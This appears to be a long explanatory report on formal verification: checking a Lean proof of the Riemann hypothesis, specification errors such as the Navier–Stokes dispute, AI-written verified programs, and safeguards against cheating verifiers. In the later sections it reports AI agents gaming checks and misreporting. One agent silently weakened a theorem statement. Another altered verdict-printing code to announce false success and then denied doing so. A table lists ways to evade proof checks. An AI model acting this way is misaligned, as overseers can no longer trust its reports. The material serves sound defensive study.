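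| nanoda on the full export | Accepts, in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the full export | Accepts, in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of the five statements with the challenge | All match |
| Lean's kernel on the full export | Still running |
| Comparator from start to finish | Still running, with statements and axioms already passed |

The comparison with the official Mathlib rules out an altered copy that, for example, changes the definition of the zeta function to make the Riemann hypothesis easier to prove.

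Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had written. A sceptic could therefore doubt his log on its own, but others can repeat the checks because he also published the exported proof (about 62 gigabytes), digital fingerprints of the files and instructions. The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities says that dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. A compromised computer could have corrupted one build, but it is hard to see how it could have corrupted all of them in the same way.

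The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it uses a reflexive type, which they did not support. A type is reflexive if one of the rules for building its elements takes a function that returns elements of the same type. An example is a tree in which a node has a separate branch for every whole number. A newer development version of con-leche supported reflexive types and, in its verified mode, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations. Anyone who cites con-leche's guarantee should therefore check that the soundness proof covers the version that gave the verdict.

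The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had examined the exported proof. Sutherland's log, from less than a day earlier, shows no verdict from the official kernel on the export and no acceptance by con-ron. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that the official kernel's run on the export and the complete Comparator run were both still going in Sutherland's update of 22 November. Other people may have finished these checks before Sutherland, or the statement may have counted the module-by-module replay, which also uses the official kernel.

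The delay was no sign of trouble. nanoda used up to 37 hours of processor time, spread over 80 threads. The official kernel uses one thread, and on Mathlib it needs about twice as much processor time as nanoda. At that rate, checking the export could take it about three days.

The unfinished runs matter less than they would have in July. They would have used the official kernel to check the inert export, where code in the proof's source files can't interfere. nanoda and con-leche had already accepted that same export. A fault in the export program could have made both results wrong, but lean4lean and the module-by-module replay read the compiled files directly. For the proof to be wrong, it would have to exploit bugs in nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, as well as a fault in con-leche that its soundness proof does not cover. Nobody has proved that such a combination is impossible,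 but no known exploit comes close to it.

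## Whether the right property was proved

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. A sound check of a program's proof ensures that the program meets its specification, but no proof can show that the specification expresses what people want, because people's wishes are not formal statements. Mathematicians face the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people must still confirm that the statement proved in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. Some researchers call the work of turning an informal wish into a formal statement "intent formalization."

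### A specification for sorting

Weaker versions of the earlier sorting specification show how easy it is to leave something out. For the input list 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3.

| What the specification requires of the output | A wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | The empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and contains the same values | 1, 1, 3 |
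| It is in order and a rearrangement of the input | None |

For any list of numbers, only one output meets the last specification, so all programs that meet it return the same answer. This isn't true for records. If a program sorts invoices by date, two invoices with the same date may come out in either order, so a company that wants to pay the larger one first has to add that to the specification.

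Even for numbers, the specification covers only the output. A program could meet it by trying every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so this could take up to 77 years at a billion orderings per second. Some specifications require only that the answer be correct if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever meets them. The program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger, or its running time could reveal something about the data, as in De Moura's encryption example. People can add requirements that rule out each of these behaviors, but only if they think of them.

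### Vacuous truth

The empty list counts as sorted because it has no items to be out of order. Logicians call a statement vacuously true if it holds only because it applies to nothing. An "if" statement is vacuously true when its assumption is impossible, because an impossible assumption is equivalent to False, and any conclusion follows from False. Suppose a specification requires correct output for every list that has more than ten items and fewer than five. No such list exists, so every program meets the specification, and a checker correctly accepts a proof that it does.

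In January 2026, Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked other Lean users about a claimed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The claimant was reportedly using a formal statement from a public collection that one user, Tomas Skrivan, remembered as mostly AI-generated.

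The statement had at least two faults. It required a smooth solution to last forever, but it stored the duration as a real number, which can't be infinite. Mirek Olšák used this to prove in a few lines of Lean that no problem has a smooth solution in this sense. The statement also let the prover choose the region of space in which the equations must hold. Its author had set a default region and apparently believed that nobody could change it. Olšák chose the empty region, which has no points where the equations could fail. This let him extend any solution past its supposed breakdown, so he could also prove that no solution breaks down. He then posted a mock "full end-to-end Lean solution" to the million-dollar problem.

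In this case people exploited a faulty statement that an AI system had probably written. Skrivan worried that an AI system could find such a trick itself and hide it in a long, plausible proof. None of the checkers in the previous sections would reject the proof, since every step would be valid.

Even if an unwanted assumption can be satisfied, it makes the theorem weaker than intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean and hosted by Google DeepMind. The collection's version of Erdős problem 124 mistakenly included an extra assumption. Aristotle, an AI system, happened to prove the statement without using that assumption, so the proof also covered the intended problem. Users can test whether a proof depends on an assumption by deleting the assumption and checking whether the proof still passes.

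### Statements written before the proof

If one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it can adjust the statement until it becomes provable. This could not have happened with the main statement in the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib.

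Their work also gives some evidence that the definitions behind the statement are right. They proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. The usual proof relies on detailed properties of the zeta function and its relatives, and badly wrong definitions would probably have blocked it. The Riemann hypothesis is also short, and mathematicians agree on its meaning. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known list of "trivial" ones, has real part ½.

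OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 also used a statement that others had written beforehand. After the discussion in January, Skrivan submitted a new version of the problem to DeepMind's collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof uses the collection's statement and changes only technical details such as imports and notation. But mathematicians disagree about whether OpenAI solved the right problem.

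### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The equations relate a fluid's velocity *u* to its pressure *p*:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with div *u* = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of viscosity (internal friction), pressure and an external force *f*. The second equation requires the divergence of the velocity to be zero, which means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time.

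Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem in 2000. It asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | A smooth solution always exists |
| B | Repeating | None | A smooth solution always exists |
| C | Unlimited | Smooth, chosen by the prover | Some flow has no smooth solution |
| D | Repeating | Smooth, chosen by the prover | Some flow has no smooth solution |

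A and C aren't opposites, since both would be true if undisturbed fluids always behaved well but some force could make a fluid blow up. Skrivan noticed this in January while drafting the formal version, but wasn't sure whether both could hold.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that, for any viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, that drives the speed of a fluid initially at rest to infinity while its total energy stays finite.

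OpenAI's model chose the flow first and derived the force from it. Any flow satisfies the equation if *f* is defined as whatever is left over after substituting in the velocity and pressure. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while *f* stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a shrinking, accelerating vortex. On its own, the vortex would need an infinite force, so the construction adds rapidly oscillating pulses around the core to cancel the infinite part.

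*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that most experts care about the case without a force, where the blowup would have to come from the fluid itself. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that "the Clay problem is settled" but the main problem for the equations is not. Howlett describes C as a loophole that the language model found and exploited. This overstates the model's role, because OpenAI assigned C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had also spent several years developing a method for blowups with a force.

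Córdoba defends the use of a force by arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. But gravity, the everyday example, could not produce this flow. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) shows that a fluid at rest stays at rest unless the force is nonconservative, which roughly means that it can stir the fluid. Gravity is conservative, and pressure balances it. A propeller can stir a fluid, but OpenAI's force is far more finely tuned than any force a propeller produces.

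Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved that OpenAI's construction needs a force of this special kind. They considered flows with two of the construction's features: a core that is exactly symmetric about an axis, and certain limits on how fast the flow's average around that axis can grow. They showed that such a flow can't blow up if the force is zero or analytic, whereas OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic. An analytic function's values in one small region determine it everywhere. If the force is analytic, the velocity is too, so the symmetry of the core extends to the surrounding flow. That rules out the asymmetric pulses, and a symmetric flow within these limits stays smooth.

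Howlett presents the result as proof that OpenAI's method can never settle the problem without a force. The theorem is narrower, because it doesn't cover a blowup that lacks either of the two features, so A and B remain open.

Some mathematicians value the result as it is. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". In his official text, he offers the four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, call OpenAI's work a major advance and rewrite part of it more readably.

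*On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (Zhang, 2026) reports that specialists were still verifying the result in November. De Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had checked the formal proof with their own checkers and it had passed. These checks are strong evidence for C if the formal statement matches Fefferman's text, but they don't show whether C was the right thing to ask for.

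*Formal Conjectures* distinguishes three ways a formal statement can misstate the intended problem: the translation may be wrong, the original text may leave out details, or the original text may differ from what its author meant. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Fefferman included the force deliberately, but many specialists wanted an answer to a different question, which doesn't quite fit any of the three. Because the four statements are explicit, both sides can still agree on which of them OpenAI claims to have proved.

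### Testing a specification

People can't prove that a specification expresses their wishes, but they can look for mistakes in it. *Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. At least 83% of the errors arose in translation, where the original text was clear but the Lean version was wrong. The true number of errors is probably higher, because 291 counts only those that people found and fixed. Yaël Dillies, who reviews new statements for the collection, admitted in January to merging wrong ones the week before.

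These figures fit a remark by a reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), who thought an invalid result was more likely to come from a misstated theorem than from a bug in Lean. Misstatements happen even when everyone is honest, but triggering the worst kernel bugs of 2026 took deliberate effort.

**Sample cases.** The simplest way to test a specification is to prove that it gives the right result on cases with known answers. For the input 3, 1, 3, a sorting specification should accept 1, 3, 3 and reject 1, 1, 3. DeepMind's collection has 2,144 small test statements of this kind and 608 general facts about its definitions, which together make up 36.4% of its statements.

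Such tests are useful because a formal definition can differ from the usual mathematical one in edge cases. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, even where the usual definition gives none. In Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, the divergence of a velocity field is therefore zero wherever the field has no derivative. Incompressibility requires zero divergence, so a flow with no derivative anywhere would count as incompressible if the statement didn't also require smoothness.

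**Wrong answers that pass.** Another test is to look for programs that meet the specification but are clearly wrong, like the ones that return an empty list or a list of zeros. For a mathematical problem, the equivalent is a suspiciously easy proof or disproof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find errors in the statements.

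The first draft that Skrivan posted for the Navier–Stokes problem would have failed this test. It required the initial velocity to be smooth and to fade at large distances, but did not require it to have zero divergence. Because a solution had to change smoothly from the start and be incompressible at every later moment, no solution could begin with a velocity that squeezes the fluid together. Anyone could therefore have "proved" a breakdown without any force by choosing such a velocity. The version in DeepMind's collection includes the missing condition.

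An untrusted AI system can help with this search. If it submits a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, a checker can confirm the proof, and people only have to judge whether the program does what they want. But the system might withhold its best finds, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the specification is right. Dillies similarly argued that AI companies, which use the collection as a benchmark, may have an incentive to keep the errors they find secret.

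Two people can each write a specification and then prove the two equivalent. One might define a rearrangement by how often each value occurs, and the other by a series of swaps. If the specifications differ, the attempted proof may reveal an input on which they disagree. If they are equivalent, any mistake must be in both, which can easily happen, as it did with Knight and Leveson's independently written programs. If both people forget about running time, for example, their specifications can be equivalent and both allow the 77-year sort.

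If someone other than the proof's producer writes the statement to be proved, the producer cannot fit the statement to a proof. Writing it early also gives other people time to find mistakes in it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that statements already in its collection were used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem.

Writing a formal statement can also reveal gaps in the original question. In Problem 978, Erdős asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that aren't divisible by a certain power of any prime. For some polynomials, one such power divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalize the question, mathematicians added conditions that exclude this case and others.

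For software, separate authorship means that the user, or someone the user trusts, writes the specification and finalizes it before the producer starts work. If the specification is too long for one person to judge, two AI systems could debate whether it leaves anything out.

### People and the physical world

OpenAI's theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous. A real fluid is made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe it at a blowup. Any proof about the physical world similarly applies only to a mathematical description of it.

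Andrew Dickson, a critic of plans to make AI safe through formal proofs, objected in 2024 that properties of people and the physical world are hard to state formally. For example, a proof that a medical robot never harms a patient would need a definition of harm that covers pain, side effects and treatment the patient would have refused. It would also need a mathematical description of the patient's body accurate enough to predict the effects of each action. A mistake in either could make the theorem worthless, and the tests described above would help little because people often disagree about which outcomes are harmful.

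This objection is strong against plans to prove that an AI system will never do harm, because nobody designed the human body to match a mathematical description. But many useful properties concern only digital objects. For example, Necula and Lee's packet filters must not write to addresses outside their permitted memory. "Address" and "write" have exact meanings inside a computer, and engineers design processors to match those meanings.

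Such narrow properties matter because attackers exploit violations of them. Metz, in the New York Times, gives the example of an application that writes too much into memory and corrupts other data. The start-up &Truth and others are building AI systems that could prove in hours or days that a program never does this. Metz adds that someone must first write the specifications, and that verified applications may still behave in unexpected ways that let attackers in, because designers can't anticipate everything.

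Physical effects can undermine digital guarantees too. A program that never writes a secret key anywhere it shouldn't can still reveal the key through the processor's power use. Ruling this out requires a mathematical description of those effects in the specification, and the proof is only as reliable as that description. A guarantee about memory also doesn't protect against an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over the password.

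## AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs

Once people have settled a specification, an AI system can write both the program and the proof that the program meets it. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) calls this "vericoding" and contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain English and accept code that may contain bugs.

### The working loop

Vericoding usually works as follows:

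1. A person settles the specification and puts it in a file, with gaps where the program and the proof belong.
2. The AI system fills the gaps.
3. A script searches the AI system's text for known ways of getting around the verifier, and the verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the error messages go back to the AI system, which can change the program, the proof or both.
5. The user keeps the program and its proof only if both checks pass, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

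*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the program must add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the two inputs. It doesn't prescribe a method, so the AI system can choose one that makes the proof easy.

How much assurance a successful check provides depends on the verifier. In Lean, the AI system writes a complete proof and the kernel checks it. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the AI system writes hints such as loop invariants, and a solver has to find the rest of the proof. That solver is normally Z3, which has a record of soundness bugs, and both tools accept its answers without a proof certificate. Tegmark told his audience that 300 lines of Python are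 enough to check a proof, which may be true of a small kernel but not of Dafny or Verus when they rely on Z3.

The loop also works less well if the AI system writes the specification. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten small Python functions into a verification language, wrote their specifications and had up to ten attempts to repair each result. When it couldn't prove a complicated requirement, it used the simplest specification available instead. Passing verification then shows that the function has some property, but perhaps not the one the user cares about.

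### What counted as a success in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models and reported that 82% of their tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one model.

| Verifier | At least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Each model had five attempts per task, or ten in one especially hard group. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because the models had trained mostly on Lean proofs about mathematics rather than programs. The models also saw the state of the proof only when an attempt failed, whereas a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

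A file counted as a success if it passed the script and the verifier. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successes, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that didn't match their originals. In about a quarter of the sample, then, the AI system had solved a different problem from the one intended. The tasks were also small, with typical solutions under 100 lines.

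Progress on the easier job of proving an existing program correct was slower than it looked. Tegmark cites a rise from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 68% is for one model and the 96% combines the results of several. The best single model had reached 89%.

### The best results of 2026

VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust released in May 2026, tests each part of the work separately. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models that VeriContest's developers tested.

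| What the model receives | What it has to write | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A description in English | The program | 92.18% |
| A description in English | The specification | 48.31% |
| The specification and the program | The proof, for Verus | 13.95% |
| A description in English | All three | 5.29% |

By October, proofs of this size were no longer an obstacle. Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a firm that develops a Rust verifier based on Lean, translated the specifications and programs of all 1,007 problems into Lean. This gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a test on ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none of those it tried.

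The comparison with 13.95% isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt, whereas Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit on scratch copies before submitting a proof, and could submit up to 40 times. But Lean can't be the main reason for the gain. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's own Verus rules, it failed on only one.

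The proofs are about Lean translations of the Rust programs, so users also have to trust the translation. The evidence that it is accurate is good but incomplete. For 105 problems, the translated program gave the same output as the original on all 19,555 test cases. Of the 1,007 translated specifications, 658 accepted every correct answer and rejected every wrong one in the benchmark's tests. An AI agent reviewed the rest, some of them only by sampling, and found no errors.

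Opus 5.5 also received a correct program and a specification that experts had reviewed. AI systems do less well when they have to write more themselves. *P³* (2026) describes a method in which an AI system plans the program and the proof together. The method solved up to 74.6% of the 189 tasks in Verina, a Lean benchmark that supplies only the specification. Bursuc and colleagues' nine models had together solved 25.4% of the same tasks, though with only five attempts each.

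Some of these programs are too slow to be useful, like the sorting program that tries every ordering. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 contest problems of medium difficulty. Only 6 of the 52 passed the contest's tests, while 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 ran out of memory. Their specifications set no limit on running time, so the AI system could use a slow method whenever that made the proof easier.

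Real projects are harder still, because a proof about one part depends on lemmas about many others. *SeVerus* (2026) takes verified Rust projects and builds series of tasks from them, removing more of this supporting material at each level for the AI agent to rebuild. With a budget of $5 per attempt, the best agent solved the final level in 52 of the 60 series it tried, but reliably solved only 35% of the levels. *Vero* (2026) counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because one missing proof may mean that the program is wrong.

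### A proof about a compiler

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a longer proof, which an AI agent wrote with help from an expert. The proof concerns one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler that translates programs from Rocq's language into C or WebAssembly. The pass rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. For example, it turns *f*(*g*(*x*)) into "let *a* be *g*(*x*), let *b* be *f*(*a*), return *b*". The theorem is that whenever the original program finishes with a result, the rewritten program finishes with a corresponding one.

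The pass already existed, but nobody had proved it correct. Paraskevopoulou had tried by hand but had given up because the proof was complex and she lacked time. She first asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to complete an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines, but it kept repeating similar failed attempts. She then had it start again, using as a template a finished proof for a related pass, which she and a colleague had published in 2021.

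The new proof has 7,783 lines of Rocq and took about 96 hours, of which the agent was active for 62.6. Paraskevopoulou sent it 114 prompts, many of which only told it to continue or which part to do next. The template has 5,294 lines and is less wordy. It took experts several months, but they also had to invent the technique. Nobody recorded how many hours Paraskevopoulou spent supervising, so we don't know how much human work the agent saved.

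At some points her help was essential. The agent's first version of the main theorem lacked a general clause needed to combine the parts of the proof. She suggested ideas for a few hard cases, and near the end of one file she corrected two proof commands by hand.

The agent also twice got a file to compile without proving what it was supposed to prove. The first time, it deleted the proof. The second time, it had to show that a program that runs forever still does so after the rewriting. The template's method requires the rewritten program to take at least as many steps as the original, but this pass can reduce the number, in one example from three to two. The agent removed the requirement from the statement without reporting the difficulty, and Rocq accepted a proof of the weaker statement. Paraskevopoulou discovered this when the final theorem needed the missing part. The agent then explained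 the problem and produced a counterexample, and the finished theorem covers only programs that stop.

Later proofs often expose a weak lemma because they depend on it. Nothing in the project depends on the final theorem, so a person has to read its statement and decide whether it is strong enough.

### Winning a verdict without doing the work

Paraskevopoulou's agent may not have intended to deceive anyone, but an AI system that is trying to pass the proof check can use the same methods and several others.

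| How to get a pass | What catches it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the goal or a falsehood | Listing every axiom, or searching for commands that skip a proof | Commands in a file that the search doesn't cover |
| Edit the user's specification | Comparing it with the user's copy | Faults that were in the user's copy from the start |
| Write a specification that demands too little | Trying wrong answers to see whether it rejects them | Wrong answers that nobody tried |
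| Meet the specification with an impractical program | Running the program with a time limit | Inputs on which nobody ran it |
| Alter the code that prints the verdict | Running the check where the AI system can't change it | Faults in the checking code itself |

The first two methods are the easiest to block. Serbanuta and colleagues let the agent fill in only the proof, require everything else to match their own copy byte for byte, and allow only Lean's three standard axioms. Rules about axioms can noticeably change a score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 at low effort solved 99 of 100 verification tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 87 under a stricter axiom policy. An extra axiom is not always an attempt to cheat, because native evaluation also adds axioms.

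If the AI system also writes the specification, the user has no specification of their own to compare it with. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for writing verified Python programs by way of Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, the part of a Dafny specification that states what the result must be. For these programs, Dafny had checked little more than that they finish and don't commit errors such as reading past the end of a list.

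The example in the model's instructions also had no postcondition, so the model was not cheating in this case. The headline figure was still misleading. Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. That figure understates how many programs had meaningful proofs, since a programmer can write a good postcondition directly in the program.

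They then tested their own system, in which every program must refer to such a specification. AI agents write the specification, so it can still be too weak. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed tests that the AI system hadn't seen. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures.

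A correct program can have a weak specification, so passing the tests doesn't show that the specification is good either. Of 1,316 VeriContest solutions that had a proof and passed the tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's checks on their specifications. One of those checks turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. The specification for the largest number would fail this check, since it accepts 0.

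### Checkers that AI agents wrote

Philipp applied vericoding to the checkers themselves. His agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs to check solvers' certificates, and proved the programs sound. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed about 5,100 lines of specification, but no person read the code or the proofs.

Most certificate formats have two checkers. The agents first defined the format in Isabelle and proved that a claim is true if its certificate is accepted. Isabelle then generated a slow checker from the definitions. Other agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a copy of the specification that follows the Isabelle version line by line. If the user runs both checkers, a false certificate gets through only if both wrongly accept it. Only the format for fixed-width machine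 numbers, including floating-point numbers, has a single checker.

It helps that the two checkers in a pair use different compilers and proof tools. But the same family of models wrote both, and the models that wrote the second had read the Isabelle files, so both checkers could contain the same misunderstanding. No one has proved that the two copies of the specification agree, although the agents reviewed them and compared the checkers' verdicts on many test cases.

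Because Verus relies on Z3, the fast checkers would have depended on one of the solvers that Philipp set out not to trust. His agents therefore modified Z3 to write certificates and checked every answer that Verus had used. All 3,726 queries, from 20 Rust packages, passed. Verifying the three fast checkers produced 3,533 of these queries, so the checkers helped certify their own proofs. The certification isn't circular, because a checker generated from Isabelle, which doesn't depend on Verus, also accepted the certificate for every query.

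The other 193 queries came from 17 example packages. Nine were from Philipp's own tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features. The perfect score therefore shows that the method covers the code he built it for, but it is unknown how well it would do on other people's programs.

The largest test covered answer-set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules. Both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs of the solver clingo. In another 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the user had chosen options that the format doesn't support. The test problems came from the same families that the agents had used during development.

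### Frozen specifications and trust manifests

Philipp protects each specification by freezing it after review. If an agent working on the program tries to edit the frozen file, a guard program blocks the edit. The agent can still report, with evidence, that the specification is unworkable. Freezing would have prevented the silent weakening that Paraskevopoulou saw, at least in the frozen statements. It doesn't fix a specification that was wrong when the reviewers approved it.

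Each finished program also comes with a trust manifest, which records everything its guarantee still depends on. The manifest lists every assumption in the proofs, every unverified program that reads input, every piece of code that prints a verdict, and the guard programs, with a reason for each. A tool compares the manifest with the code and reports any difference.

The code that prints the verdict belongs on the list, though it may look trivial. When Philipp's tests swapped the two commands that end a checker, Verus still accepted the program, which now printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The soundness proof had covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. The agents extended the proof to cover the choice of command and froze the code that does the printing.

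The agents' own tests missed other faults too. One tool, which checks that Verus's queries to Z3 have the intended meaning, reported complete success throughout six rounds of review, but four of those rounds found errors in the definitions it relies on. In one round, a reviewer built a query that passed every check even though the proof was bogus, because two programs interpreted the same unusual symbol differently.

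### Defects in existing checkers and solvers

Philipp compared verdicts across tools and found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads 010 as 8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, drat-trim reads it as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false, and accepts a one-line "proof" that the formula has no solution.

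The solver Sundance makes a different kind of mistake. It ignores the commands that add an assumption temporarily and then withdraw it. If a user assumes *x* = 1, withdraws that, and then assumes *x* = 2, Sundance reports a contradiction. Philipp's verified checker for LRAT certificates accepts Sundance's proof, because it is a valid proof that *x* can't be both 1 and 2. To catch the mistake, a checker has to read the user's original question, as Philipp's checkers for Z3's certificates do.

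Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the developers of the answer-set solver clasp had fixed both defects reported in it, and Z3's developers had closed all three reports, two with a fix. None of the defects affected his certified results.

### A test with seeded defects

To find out whether his safeguards would stop a cheating agent, Philipp planted defects and ran them through the real checks.

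| Planted defect | Number | Passed before repairs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False LRAT certificates | 5 | 0 | The verified checker rejected them |
| Faulty translations of Verus's queries | 39 | 0 | The translation checker rejected them |
| Edits to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | The guard watched the editing tools but not shell commands |
| Hidden commands that skip a proof | 4 | 2 | The search missed one in an unusual type of file and one split across two lines |
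| Tests that test nothing | 7 | 7 | No tool looked for them |
| Changes to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | The manifest listed this code but didn't freeze it |

The verified checkers stopped every attack on them, but the tools that enforce the rules had six gaps. The table lists five, two of which involve hidden commands. The sixth was that nothing forced anyone to run the translation checker, which had worked only because the agents were told to use it.

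Philipp repaired all six, and every planted defect then failed. This is limited evidence that the repairs work, because he already knew this list when he wrote them. His first repair to the printing code stopped the original attack, but two variants got past it. He had wanted AI agents to invent attacks freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one agent altered the printing code so that a hidden setting made it announce success for a rejected proof, and the agent then wrote in its final report that it had created nothing.

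A more basic weakness is that the guards run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could use a Python script to change a protected file and then update the manifest to match. The obvious remedy, which Philipp leaves for later, is to keep the specifications and guards on an account or computer that the agents can't reach. He is also the only author of the study, which describes a single project. Other people can rerun the checkers on the certificates, but his account of the agents' behaviour doesn't show how common that behaviour is.

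Even a separate computer would not stop a backdoor that the specification permits. The frozen LRAT specification requires only soundness, so a checker could reject valid proofs whenever the input contains a secret pattern and still meet the specification. It could also copy everything it reads to an outsider. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, but he argues that none of his tools would detect one. A reviewer could rule out the first by also requiring completeness, and the second by requiring a proof that the checker doesn't send its input anywhere else.

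## Bugs in software that has been verified

Philipp's checker with the swapped commands gave wrong verdicts even though its soundness proof was still valid. A verified program meets its specification if the compiler, the processor, the network and everything else outside the proof behave as the proof assumes. The program can still fail in a way the specification doesn't rule out, or because an assumption is false.

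| Source of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The specification leaves out a property | A 156-byte file makes a decompression program run out of memory |
| The surroundings break an assumption | A network delivers a message twice, and a database becomes inconsistent |
| Unverified code around the verified core has a bug | A wrapper crashes on an error that the verified routine reported correctly |
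| The compiler or runtime has a bug | Lean's runtime sets aside 23 bytes of memory and lets a program read a much longer file into them |
| The hardware doesn't work as described | A processor lets ordinary programs read the operating system's memory |

A runtime is the code that every compiled program in a language relies on while running, for example to obtain memory. These failures are in addition to errors in the proof checker.

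### What the seL4 proof assumes

In 2009 the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 proved that about 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract description of the kernel requires. Their proof assumes that:

- the C compiler translates the code correctly;
- several hundred lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct;
- the boot code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel into the right starting state;
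- the processor works as described, and the kernel manages its caches correctly;
- devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or trustworthy.

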